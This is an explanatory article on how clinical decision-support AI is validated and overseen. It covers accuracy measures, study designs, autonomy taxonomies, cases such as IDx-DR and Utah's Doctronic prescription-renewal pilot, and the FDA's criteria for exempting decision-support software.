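# Human oversight and clinical validation of decision-support AI in medicine

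## What does clinical decision-support AI do, and how is it tested?

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Older systems apply rules written by people, such as one that warns a doctor who orders two drugs that interact. Newer systems use machine learning. Developers fit a model to a large set of past records, images or text, and the model then produces a risk score, a mark on an image or a written comment for a new patient.

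A doctor can read a hand-written rule and judge whether it makes sense, but a learned model has no such rules to read. Most of what we know about its behaviour therefore comes from testing it, and testing methods differ considerably in what they can show.

### Three tools in use

Sepsis is a disordered reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. Treatment works better the earlier it starts, so an early warning is useful to hospitals. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes COMPOSER, an alert that two emergency departments in San Diego switched on in December 2022. Every hour, the program uses each patient's laboratory results, vital signs, age, sex, other illnesses and medicines to compute the risk that sepsis will begin within four hours. If the record is too unlike the cases in the training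 data, the program labels the patient indeterminate. Otherwise, a score above a fixed threshold triggers a notice when a nurse opens the patient's chart, along with the main factors behind the score. The program orders no tests or treatment itself. The nurse picks one of three replies: no infection suspected, tests or treatment already under way, or "will notify MD immediately", in which case the nurse can message the physician from the same window.

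COMPOSER is a local product, while the Epic Sepsis Model, from the hospital-records company Epic Systems, is far more widespread. The Epic model's second version recalculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and Epic counted 731 hospitals using it in August 2025, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

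In breast screening, Transpara, a program from ScreenPoint Medical, analyses a set of X-ray images. It marks suspicious calcifications (specks of calcium) and soft-tissue lesions on each view of the breast, and scores the whole exam from 1 to 10. The makers set the scale so that about a tenth of exams receive each score, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*. A score of 10 therefore puts a woman's exam among the most suspicious tenth, but does not mean that she probably has cancer. Two radiologists traditionally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of the software, the score determined whether one or two radiologists read the exam, and the marks guided where they looked, Lund University reports.

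*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a text-based tool built into the electronic record at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. The clinicians there are mostly clinical officers with three years of training and a supervised internship. Each time a clinician completes a key field (the complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis or prescriptions) and moves on, the record system sends everything typed so far to a large language model, along with a summary of local guidelines and some sample answers. Penda used OpenAI's GPT-4o, partly because it was fast. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green needs no response, yellow appears as a bell that the clinician may ignore, and red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician still decides what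 to do about the patient.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes one such visit. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old's fever and stuffy nose were a cold until a yellow prompt pointed to his raised heart rate. She listened to his chest, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time. The story illustrates how the designers meant the tool to work, but finding out how often it works that way requires counting cases.

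### Measuring accuracy

To test a tool that flags patients for a disease, testers compare its flags with who really had the disease. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the tool flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged. A nurse who sees an alert, however, wants to know how likely that patient is to be sick. That likelihood is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the condition. PPV depends on both the tool and the prevalence, meaning how common the condition is among the patients the tool screens.

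The formula comes from counting heads. Sick patients with a flag make up sensitivity × prevalence of the whole group. Healthy patients with a flag make up (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). So:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Take a tool with sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, and run it on 1,000 patients.

| | Half are sick | 2% are sick |
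|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 500 | 20 |
| Sick and flagged | 450 | 18 |
| Healthy patients | 500 | 980 |
| Healthy but flagged | 50 | 98 |
| All flagged | 500 | 116 |
| PPV | 90% | 15.5% |

The tool is the same in both columns, but where few patients are sick, wrongly flagging 10% of the many healthy ones produces more than five false alarms for every true one.

Real prevalences cover this range and go below it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses a dataset of 894 women with ovarian tumours, of whom 49% had cancer. In the four US health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, between 2.2% and 7.1% of hospital visits involved sepsis. Breast screening in the MASAI trial found five or six cancers per 1,000 women at the interim analysis, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion*.

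The same arithmetic applies when the Epic model is used on real patients. Wong and colleagues chose a threshold at each site that gave a sensitivity of 60%. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, specificity was 96%, 1.8% of the visits analyzed involved sepsis, and the PPV was 20%. Oregon Health & Science University had a lower specificity, 88%, but a higher PPV, 26%, because sepsis was more common there, at 6.4% of visits. The PPV also depends on what is counted as a case. These figures treat a whole hospital visit as one case. When the researchers instead took each score separately and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours, the PPV was between 2% and 4% at all four sites.

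How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what an alarm leads to and how much harm a missed case does. For the ovarian tumours, doctors often choose extensive over conservative surgery when the estimated risk of cancer is at least 10%. Van Calster and colleagues explain that this threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessarily extensive operations for each one on a real cancer. Clinicians from different countries put the threshold anywhere from 5% to 40%. A PPV of 15.5% could therefore be acceptable for one decision and far too low for another.

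Moving the threshold also changes sensitivity and specificity. A lower threshold catches more sick patients but also flags more healthy ones. Researchers who want to compare models without choosing a threshold usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUROC equals the chance that the model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Van Calster and colleagues defend the measure against critics who call it misleading for rare conditions, but they insist that no AUROC is high enough to make a model "useful", because it doesn't reflect how much harm each kind of error does. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC of the four health systems, 0.92 compared with Oregon's 0.85, but a lower PPV than Oregon.

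The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave it unchanged, even though a woman who almost certainly has cancer would then appear to have a risk under 1%. Checking calibration catches such errors by comparing predicted risks with observed rates. Among patients to whom a model assigns a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 should turn out to have the condition. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports that ScreenPoint expects 0.25, 4 and 167 cancers per 1,000 exams in Transpara's low, intermediate and elevated categories. If a clinic found only 80 per 1,000 in the elevated category, the expected figure would overstate the risk for its patients, however well the software ranked them.

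Good discrimination (the ranking that AUROC measures) and good calibration don't establish whether acting on the model is better than treating everyone or treating no one. To assess this, Van Calster and colleagues recommend net benefit, which subtracts false positives from true positives after multiplying the false positives by a weight set by the threshold. At a 10% threshold, each false positive counts one-ninth as much as a true positive. In the 2% column above, that gives 18 minus about 11, a net gain equivalent to about seven true positives per 1,000 patients. This calculation assumes that clinicians follow every flag and that treatment works as hoped.

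### What each kind of test can answer

Statistics about the model cannot test those assumptions. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, point out that most published studies of medical AI report measures such as AUROC on historical data, where no clinician saw the output and no patient's care could change. Such a study can establish that a signal exists, but not whether physicians act differently when they see it or whether their patients then do better.

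| Way of testing | What the testers do | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Internal retrospective validation | Run the tool on past records from the same source as its training data | Is the model accurate? |
| External retrospective validation | Run it on past records from a place or period that played no part in building it | Is the model accurate elsewhere? |
| Silent trial | Run it on live patient data and hide the output from clinicians | Is the model accurate on current patients? |
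| Reader study | Have clinicians judge stored cases with and without the tool | Does the clinician decide better, at least on stored cases? |
| Prospective observational study | Fix a plan, enrol patients and follow them, without using chance to assign the tool | Is the model accurate in use? Sometimes also: do decisions and patient outcomes differ where clinicians have it? |
| Randomised trial | Let chance decide who receives care with the tool and who without | Does the clinician decide better, and does the patient fare better? |

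Researchers do not always use these names strictly. Some split one hospital's records at random, build the model on one part, test it on the rest and call this external validation. *Preoperative Prediction of Difficult Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of models for gallbladder surgery, classes it as internal validation because all the patients come from one population. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) note that silent trials are also called "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation". Another synonym is "shadow deployment".

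A silent trial can expose problems that tests on stored data miss. *The silent trial* reports that one model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants had an AUROC of 0.90 before its silent trial and 0.50, no better than guessing, during it. Its developers traced the fall to differences in the patients and the image format, and after corrections the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets. Because clinicians never see the output, a silent trial cannot show how the model affects their decisions. The evidence on accuracy is often limited too. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies, most of which reported technical measures, but far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians on site established about the patient.

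Reader studies test how clinicians perform with AI support, but don't involve live patients. In one experiment that Taj and colleagues review, researchers randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through standardised diagnostic cases with GPT-4 or with only their usual resources, then scored their reasoning. Randomisation made the comparison fair, but the experiment provides no evidence about patient outcomes because no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

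Observational studies can follow real patients without showing whether an AI tool helps them. Wong and colleagues analysed 227,091 hospital visits after the new Epic model went live, but they say they did not design the study to measure its effect on outcomes such as death. Boussina and colleagues compared deaths before and after COMPOSER's launch, though without random assignment they could not tell whether the alert caused any difference.

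The randomised trial of AI Consult assessed both clinicians' work and patients' outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. They randomised clinicians because one who kept switching between the two conditions would carry over habits from one to the other. A panel of experts graded the notes from 2,000 visits, including whether the diagnosis and treatment plan were appropriate. Separately, the researchers followed more than 9,000 patients for treatment failure within 14 days. A trial can find better treatment plans without finding better patient recovery, or the reverse.

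Few tools reach this stage, and the case for using the rest depends on two assumptions. The first is that accuracy on past records predicts benefit to patients. This has some appeal because a model that cannot tell the sick from the healthy is unlikely to help anyone, and testing on old records is cheap, while outcome trials can be enormous. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the Kenyan trial, told Michigan Public that it would take about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference in treatment failures, which are rare in primary care.

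The other assumption is that a reviewing clinician makes up for weak evidence. A nurse and a physician review COMPOSER's score before it affects the patient's care, at least one radiologist reads every mammogram in the Swedish trial, and in Nairobi the clinical officer makes the final decision. If these clinicians reliably reject bad suggestions and accept good ones, a tool of unproven value can do little harm. But they would have to do this at the pace of ordinary work, which for Njeri's team can mean five or six patients an hour.

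## What makes a tool assistive rather than autonomous?

A tool is assistive if a clinician must interpret its output and act on it, and autonomous if it reaches a clinical conclusion or takes an action without a clinician reviewing that case. These definitions combine several criteria that do not always coincide in practice.

Making the final decision about a patient and carrying it out are separate steps, and software can do either one. A doctor can approve an order that software then sends to the pharmacy, and a receptionist can book a referral that only the software judged necessary. Human review can mean that a clinician looks at every case before anything happens, or only that a clinician checks the system's overall record. A clinic that audits one case in twenty can truthfully claim human oversight, even though nobody checks the output for the other nineteen patients.

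The main classifications weigh these matters differently, so a tool can be autonomous under one scheme and assistive under another.

### Three classifications

The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes US doctors use to bill for their services. An appendix to the codes sorts medical software by its output. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that the panel revised the definitions in May 2026 because applicants struggled to tell the categories apart, and that 43 codes have been classified this way so far.

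Under the revised definitions in the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, assistive software presents clinically relevant data without deriving a score or category and without drawing conclusions. Augmentative software does derive such a measure, for example a risk score, and the measure must contribute to the patient's care. Autonomous software goes further and interprets the data with no physician involved along the way, ending in a definitive diagnosis or a specific recommendation. It comes in three levels:

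- **Level I:** a physician must accept or reject the recommendation.
- **Level II:** the action will go ahead, but the physician first gets a reasonable chance to stop it, for instance through an alert.
- **Level III:** the software starts the action itself, and the action continues unless a physician steps in.

A Level I tool leaves the decision with the physician but still counts as autonomous, because the label depends on whether the software or the physician interprets the data. Richard Frank, who co-chaired the group that drafted the taxonomy, says in the AMA's *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services* that autonomous devices will remain "under the judgment of the prudent physician". Under the appendix, developers should validate an augmentative output against a measure already in clinical use or, if there is none, for its effect on how doctors manage patients.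 Accuracy on a new measure is not enough, but developers do not have to prove that patients do better.

Bitterman and colleagues proposed a different scale in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2020. *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a summary from Harvard, describes the scale as a risk-based model to inform regulation and clinical evaluation. At levels 1 and 2 the software is assistive, meaning it presents data or supports a decision that the clinician makes. Levels 3 to 5 are autonomous and differ mainly in whether a clinician is available as backup. Software that recommends a biopsy from a mammogram would be at level 3 if a clinician were ready to take over, and at level 4 if not. Level 5 software also has no backup, and its use is not restricted to particular patients or settings.

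Newer systems can prepare orders, message patients and start multi-step workflows. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a five-level gradient for such systems. The level names below come from the paper, and the example is only an illustration.

| Level | Name | A patient is running out of blood-pressure tablets |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The software displays recent readings and the current dose |
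| A1 | Advisory decision support | It suggests renewing the prescription |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It fills in the renewal, which a doctor must approve before it goes out |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It sends the renewal itself, within limits that people set in advance |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It adjusts the treatment over the following months as new readings arrive |

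Two boundaries matter most on this scale. The first, between A1 and A2, is what Liu and Liu call the action-enablement boundary, where software begins to prepare orders that are ready to execute. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* gives a current example, an Epic product that can search a patient's clinical data and fill in sets of orders. A doctor who only receives advice has to think about the drug and the dose to write the order, but can approve a prepared order with a click. Liu and Liu therefore require explicit, informed authorisation for that particular case before the order goes out.

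The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. From A3 onward, the software may act without anyone authorising the individual patient's case at the time, although people may have approved that general type of case beforehand.

Liu and Liu assign a level to a task and its action within a particular workflow, so one product can have several levels at once. The next table classifies three tools from the previous section under each scheme, along with IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the eye, and Doctronic, which renews prescriptions in Utah. The AMA's *Appendix S* (2025) lists retinal imaging as its example of an autonomous service. The other classifications apply the schemes' definitions, and some are debatable.

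| Example | AMA billing taxonomy | Bitterman levels | A0–A4 gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER's sepsis alert | Augmentative | 2 | A1 |
| Transpara's marks and score on a mammogram | Assistive (marks), augmentative (score) | 1 (marks), 2 (score) | A1 |
| AI Consult's suggestions in Nairobi | Autonomous, Level I | 2 | A1 |
| IDx-DR | Autonomous, Level I | 3 or 4 | A3 for issuing the result, A1 for the referral |
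| Doctronic, physician approves each renewal first | Autonomous, Level I | 2 | A2 |
| Doctronic, physician reviews afterwards or by sampling | Autonomous, Level III | 3 | A3 |

AI Consult and IDx-DR share a billing category because both can recommend a specific next step. But a clinical officer using AI Consult in Nairobi has examined the patient and can see why a suggestion is wrong, while a primary care doctor who receives a result from IDx-DR usually can't judge the retina. For safety, the A0–A4 gradient seems the most useful of the three because it is based directly on whether a person authorised the case.

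### IDx-DR: screening eyes without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors can prevent much of the resulting blindness if they find the damage early, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes get eye exams as often as recommended. IDx-DR lets a primary care clinic do the screening. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, now sells it as LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*.

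A clinic staff member takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks whether the images are good enough. Separate detectors then search for typical signs of retinopathy, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and another algorithm combines their findings into a single result that indicates whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested this prospectively in 10 US primary care practices. Between January and July 2017, the trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes who had no symptoms and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The staff who ran the system had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. The company, then called IDx, paid for the study, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the company away from it.

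Every participant also had a more thorough examination for comparison. Certified photographers took stereo images covering more than twice as much of the retina, plus a scan that measures its thickness. Three expert readers in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's results. Partway through, the researchers began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to make sure they had enough cases, and they later corrected the specificity for this.

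Of the 819 participants who could be fully analysed, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software flagged 173 of them. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity as low as 75% and a specificity as low as 77.5%, which it did comfortably. The researchers also report beating an 85% target for sensitivity. The estimate was above 85%, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be slightly below the target.

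The results exclude 33 people from whom the software could not obtain usable images, 10 of whom had the disease, and another 40 who lacked a complete expert grading. If the software had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. An almost identical version had reached 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity in the study partly to the tougher comparison and partly to a less selective group of patients.

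The 25 missed patients are especially important because the software is autonomous. When it clears someone, no specialist looks at the photographs, and the next chance to find the disease may be the following year's screening. Most of the 25 had less advanced disease, but when the researchers also counted swelling that only the thickness scan revealed, the software had missed 4 of 51 cases that threatened sight. The software also screens for only one disease. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma that an eye doctor might have noticed, and the software did not flag six of them.

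An eye doctor might also have missed the retinopathy. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining patients directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading standard. Many patients never see an ophthalmologist, so their realistic alternative to the software is no exam.

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI it had allowed in any field of medicine. Health care providers may use it only to detect more-than-mild retinopathy in adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, the same population its trial enrolled. Later products, including AEYE-DS, have followed the same route. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of AEYE-DS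 with more than 1,200 patients. Like the IDx-DR trial, these studies measured accuracy, not how much sight the screening saves.

*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes IDx-DR as a screening tool that selects patients for referral without a physician reviewing the image at the point of care. A doctor still makes the final diagnosis of anyone the software flags. A false alarm therefore leads to a visit with a specialist, who can correct it, but no specialist checks the result when the software wrongly clears a patient.

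*Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, defines autonomous systems as ones that make clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator assumes medical liability. It would be hard to justify blaming a family doctor when the system misreads an image that the doctor had neither the duty nor the training to read. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* notes that the manufacturer takes on this liability by contract, and describes the arrangement as exceptional.

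### Doctronic: renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing software that may eventually renew prescriptions, whereas IDx-DR only issues a finding. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive rules so that a company can test a product under supervision. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (January 2026) described the Doctronic pilot as the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals.

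The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which was signed on 24 October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title, describes how Doctronic's system renews prescriptions. A patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, and sends the case to a physician if it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose. It then asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and whether the drug is working. If the answers fit the guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days.

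The system is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. Complicated or contradictory cases go to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for one at any time. The 192 entries on the approved list vary widely in risk. They include vitamin E as well as the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding.

Physician review loosens in phases:

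| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the system has issued it |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

These samples are small for detecting rare harm. A common rule of thumb divides 3 by the number of cases to find the highest rate still compatible with seeing no events. If physicians found no dangerous renewal among 250, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. After another 1,000 without one, the limit would be about 0.24%. The proposal's benchmarks include how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no passing figure. As evidence of readiness, Doctronic cites a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of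 cases, but this measures agreement on a different task from renewals.

Under the agreement, Utah also promises not to discipline clinicians for relying on the AI if they are only the named prescriber for a renewal and have no contact with the patient. The prescription carries a clinician's name, but in Phase Three there is a 90–95% chance that no physician will review it in the monthly sample. Patients keep their right to sue if the system harms them.

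Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked Utah to suspend the pilot. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the pilot is already safe because a licensed physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. This is a fair defence of Phase One, but the board was worried about the AI authorising refills on its own, which is the purpose of the later phases.

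About three months after the Doctronic pilot launched, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and the company rated the system's disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential weaknesses. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. In May, its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record.

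*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that physicians were still reviewing every refill in July, when Doctronic told the Associated Press that it expected to move to full automation soon. The FDA had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among Utah's pilots on 9 October, two weeks before the original 12-month term was due to end.

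In October, Utah added AI pilots for acne treatment, prescription refills and pelvic-floor care plans, which could eventually provide care without human review, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*. Nolla Health's acne pilot allows its AI to write a patient's first prescription, which Doctronic's agreement did not allow. Like Doctronic's, the acne pilot has three stages of physician review, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

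### Assistive on paper, autonomous in effect

All these labels describe a tool's nominal autonomy, the role its maker or contract assigns to it. This can differ considerably from its effective autonomy, which is how much its output determines what happens to patients in practice.

If software prepares renewals and 2% of them contain an error, a reviewing doctor who catches a share *c* of the errors lets 2% × (1 − *c*) of renewals go out wrong. Catching nine errors in ten lowers that rate to 0.2%, while approving everything leaves it at 2%, the same as if the software had sent the renewals itself. Both arrangements are A2 on paper, but only the first is A2 in substance. Experiments on over-reliance give some reason to doubt that *c* is reliably high.

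Agreement rates alone can't establish whether the AI in Utah is nearly always right or physicians approve whatever appears on the screen, because either would produce very frequent agreement. Asking physicians to decide before they see the AI's answer would help distinguish the two, as would adding a few deliberately wrong renewals to the queue.

Software can also affect care by sorting the work. Suppose a program ranks brain scans by urgency and a radiologist eventually reads them all. The program makes no diagnosis, but if it wrongly ranks a patient with a bleed last, that patient will wait longest without any clinician having approved the wait. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, Transpara's marks on the image are advice, but using its score to decide whether one or two radiologists read the image seems closer to A3, since that decision takes effect without anyone authorising it for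 the individual woman.

Software is least assistive when clinicians never see the cases it handles. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and Porter, 2025) proposes doing this openly, with the AI handling a defined subset of cases alone and supporting clinicians on the rest. The paper argues that this could perform better overall than existing ways of pairing clinicians with AI, and might save clinicians time. A clinic could do the same thing less openly if it stopped reading exams that its "assistive" software scored as low risk. Transpara's maker expects 0.25 cancers per 1,000 exams in its lowest risk category. At that rate, 50,000 unread exams would include 12 or 13 cancers. Radiologists would have missed some of these anyway, and might find more elsewhere with the time saved, so leaving the exams unread could be worthwhile. But the clinic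 would have chosen to use the software autonomously, even though the code had not changed.

A missing alert is less serious when people continue to look after the patient. If COMPOSER fails to flag someone with sepsis, the emergency department's nurses and doctors can still notice that the patient is getting worse, whereas a mammogram that no person reads has no equivalent safeguard.

Regulators still have good reason to go by intended use, the maker's statement of who should use a tool, on which patients and for what purpose. They can read it before the tool goes on sale, check that the trial matches it and hold the maker to it. A tool's effective autonomy varies with the ward, the hour and the doctor, so the maker cannot promise it in advance. IDx-DR shows the benefit of relying on intended use. Its intended use explicitly leaves out the specialist, so the trial had to test the software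 without one.

This argument is persuasive about allowing a tool on to the market, but weaker about what happens after a hospital installs it. Hospitals can measure how long clinicians spend on each review, how often they overrule the software and how many cases nobody opens. Liu and Liu propose that hospitals keep a written record of what the software may do and under what conditions, support it with evidence from the place where the software runs, and reduce or suspend the software's authority when those conditions fail. They acknowledge that independent researchers still need to test whether different people would assign the same levels and how much work the scheme would create. US law relies more on the product's design. One of its four criteria for exempting decision-support software from device regulation is whether clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation,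 but meeting it does not show that busy clinicians will do so.

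## When does US law exempt a tool because a clinician can check it?

A company that sells a medical device in the United States must follow the FDA's device rules and often needs the agency's permission before the first sale. Software that falls outside the legal definition of a device needs no such permission. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act narrowed that definition by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a decision-support function is not a device if its maker intends it to meet all four of these criteria:

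1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives that professional recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
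4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

The FDA calls software that meets all four criteria "non-device CDS". The test applies to each function separately, so one product can contain both exempt and regulated parts.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document issued on 6 January and corrected on 29 January, explains how the agency currently interprets the criteria. Guidance creates no enforceable duties, but companies use it to judge which products the agency intends to oversee. This document replaced a September 2022 version that many companies and their lawyers disliked.

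### What may go into the software

The first criterion excludes software that analyses medical images or signals, however easily a clinician could check the result. Medical images include X-rays, scans, and ordinary photographs if the software analyses them for a medical purpose. Transpara and IDx-DR cannot qualify because they analyse such images. Signals include the electrical trace from heart leads and the chemical reaction inside a laboratory instrument, but a finished laboratory result, such as a potassium level in the patient's record, is ordinary medical information.

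A pattern is a series of repeated measurements. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between a single reading and a continuous stream, and its examples show roughly where it draws the line.

| Input | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| One blood glucose result from a laboratory | Medical information |
| Average steps per day of a patient with lung disease | Acceptable |
| Daily blood chemistry results of a hospital patient | Acceptable |
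| Hourly heart rate and blood oxygen readings | Pattern |
| Readings from a continuous glucose monitor, taken every 30 minutes | Pattern |
| Five successive intervals between heartbeats from a portable recorder | Pattern |

The 2026 version adds that routine vital signs from separate clinical visits generally do not form a pattern. A company whose tool reads vital signs every four hours still cannot tell from these examples whether those readings form one.

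The second criterion became easier to meet in 2026. In 2022, the FDA had limited "medical information about a patient" to information that clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients. Baumhardt, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Incredible Shrinking Exemption*, asked who would decide what clinicians normally discuss, and what records a developer would need to prove it. Information can now qualify even if clinicians rarely discuss it, provided that well-understood and accepted sources, such as textbooks, guidelines and peer-reviewed studies, support its relevance to the patient's care.

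This still limits machine learning, which can find predictors that no guideline lists. The law firm Covington notes that the FDA does not address tools built on novel data or emerging evidence.

### Who receives the advice, and how specific it may be

Software can meet the third criterion only if it advises health care professionals, who include nurses, pharmacists and physical therapists. Software that advises patients or their caregivers remains a device, though the FDA may choose not to regulate some patient-facing tools under other policies. The exemption could not cover Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah once no professional reviews them in advance.

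The software must also inform the professional's judgment without replacing or directing it. The FDA accepts lists of options, including lists in order of priority, but not a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive." In 2022 it applied this strictly, treating software as a device if it offered one solution instead of a list or calculated a risk score for a particular disease. According to Covington, this seemed to require developers to offer a list of options even when only one was clinically appropriate.

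Under the 2026 version, the FDA will not enforce device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. This is enforcement discretion, so the requirements still apply to that software. The agency also deleted the statement that risk scores always fail.

Lawyers disagree about the legal status of software that gives a single recommendation. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, an analysis by the law firm Cooley, treats it as potentially non-device CDS. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) concludes that it still fails the third criterion and that the FDA has merely chosen not to regulate it. The wording of the guidance supports the second reading. The outcome is the same today for a company selling such a tool, but the FDA could end its enforcement discretion without any change in the law.

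The FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", and its examples fit the phrase loosely. One is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics, although doctors can often choose between several suitable drugs. Another predicts cardiovascular risk, which is an estimate rather than an option.

### What the clinician needs in order to check

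To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that vendors give clinicians the following, in plain language:

- **Purpose:** what the software is for, which professionals should use it and for which patients.
- **Inputs:** what information it needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good it must be.
- **Method and data:** the general approach, such as statistical modelling or machine learning, and the data behind it, so that clinicians can judge whether those patients resemble their own.
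- **Validation:** the results of studies that tested the software, including groups of patients in whom nobody tested it or its accuracy varied widely.
- **This patient:** the facts that bear on the recommendation, and any input that was missing, corrupted or unexpected.

Vendors may use other methods that also allow independent review. The list is largely the same as in 2022, but the FDA now asks for a level of detail that suits the user and warns against information overload. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome the change because the earlier demands seemed almost impossible to meet without disclosing trade secrets.

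In two of the FDA's examples, a program searches a database of clinical studies for patients with a similar diagnosis and background, then ranks approved treatments. The first program ranks cancer drugs and meets the fourth criterion because it provides the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient and lists the drugs' warnings. The second ranks treatments for depression without this information, so it is a device.

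A large training set does not make up for missing disclosure. The FDA describes software that uses the radiologist's written report and the patient's record to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, but it is not exempt because the clinician cannot see which inputs it used, whether the validation data were independent of the training data, or which variables drove the recommendation.

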